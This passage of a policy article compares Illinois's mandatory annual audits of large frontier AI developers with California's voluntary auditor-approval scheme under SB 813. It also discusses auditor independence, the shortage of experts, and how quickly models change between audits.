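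No developer has to hire one of these organisations. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a voluntary and flexible framework. The law does give developers a modest incentive, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can treat an audit that met one of the identified standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

| | Illinois | California (SB 813) |
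|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody |
| Who audits | A competent third party that the developer chooses and pays | An organisation approved by the state, if a developer hires one |
| Criteria | The Act's requirements and the developer's own framework | The state will identify standards, and auditors propose their own metrics and methods |
| Level of assurance | Not specified | Not specified |
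| Evaluation protocol | None named | None named |

The final version of SB 813 is less ambitious than an earlier one, which included assessments against an "advanced safety standard" in its definition of an audit, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The law now defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. To be approved, an organisation still has to show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

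A second California bill, AB 1405, also concerns auditors. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version defined a covered audit as one that a state statute requires an independent third party to carry out. Under that definition, the bill would have little effect until another law required such an audit.

A developer that needs an auditor under the Illinois law could choose one already vetted under the California law. But California's deadline for setting up its approval process is the same day the Illinois requirement begins, so few or no auditors may be approved in time for the first audits.

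### Who pays the auditor

Both laws forbid fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again. This is a reasonable worry, since X replaced a critical auditor under Europe's Digital Services Act.

Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, restricting consulting work for audit clients, and imposing waiting periods when people move between AI companies and audit firms. They also want auditors to avoid depending on any one client. Outside AI, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees is a common warning sign. If all its clients paid the same amount, a specialist firm would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there are few frontier developers. They suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could also work for clients other than frontier developers.

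Raising the limit would make the rule easier to meet but would not reduce the dependence. It would be better for someone else to choose the auditor. A state could, for example, assign one from an approved list and bill the developer. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to make progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors, and would require payment from another source at AAL-3.

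They also call for a body to oversee AI auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does in the United States for firms that audit listed companies. The AI body could ask a second auditor to repeat some of the work with the same access, and withdraw accreditation from firms that audit badly.

### Too few experts

Finding people to do an audit will probably be harder than paying for it, because an audit team may need to understand machine learning, computer security, biological weapons and corporate governance. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that Illinois covers.

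Many of the people who know most about frontier AI own shares in the companies that make it, so excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone who directly owns shares in a company from leading its audit, but would let them help if they disclosed their holdings. Brundage and colleagues would also train academics and let a lead auditor hire specialists from several organisations.

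Small audit firms may be reluctant to take on the riskiest developers. A critical report could damage a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and even a groundless lawsuit might ruin the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice. The protection would have to be narrow, or nobody might be liable for harm that a careless auditor missed.

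They also warn that demanding more audits than the available experts can do encourages people to cut corners. Illinois has allowed about 18 months between the signing of its law and the first audit requirement. That may be enough time to find people who can review policies and controls, but it is a short time to train a biologist to test a language model.

### Models that change before the report is out

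Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. A developer that kept up this pace would release three or four models between annual audits. Even a rapid review, which they expect to take six to eight weeks and provide only limited assurance, would take 38% to 51% of the time between releases.

The dangers change quickly too. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. Auditors following a plan that the board approved in the summer could have been testing for the wrong threat by autumn.

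Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine each part of a company as often as it tends to change. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, look at models after a major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor settings continuously. A certificate would list the conditions it depended on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and would lapse or be downgraded if those conditions changed.

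Suspending a certificate when the system changes is sensible, but there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger it. A certificate would hardly ever be valid if every adjustment to a filter suspended it. But if only a new model did, a company could make large changes and call them an update. Continuous monitoring also requires expensive software, as well as access that developers may not want to give.

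Illinois's annual audit is best suited to things that change slowly, such as the company's framework, lines of responsibility and internal controls. It is much weaker evidence about a model released last week. Developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, but the auditor may not look at those assessments until months later.

From 2029, the state's emergency management agency must report on the law each year and can recommend changes. It could recommend that every audit report state its level of assurance and that developers register their test plans before each release. The annual auditor could then check what the developer had promised to test, even if the developer had already replaced the tested model with another.
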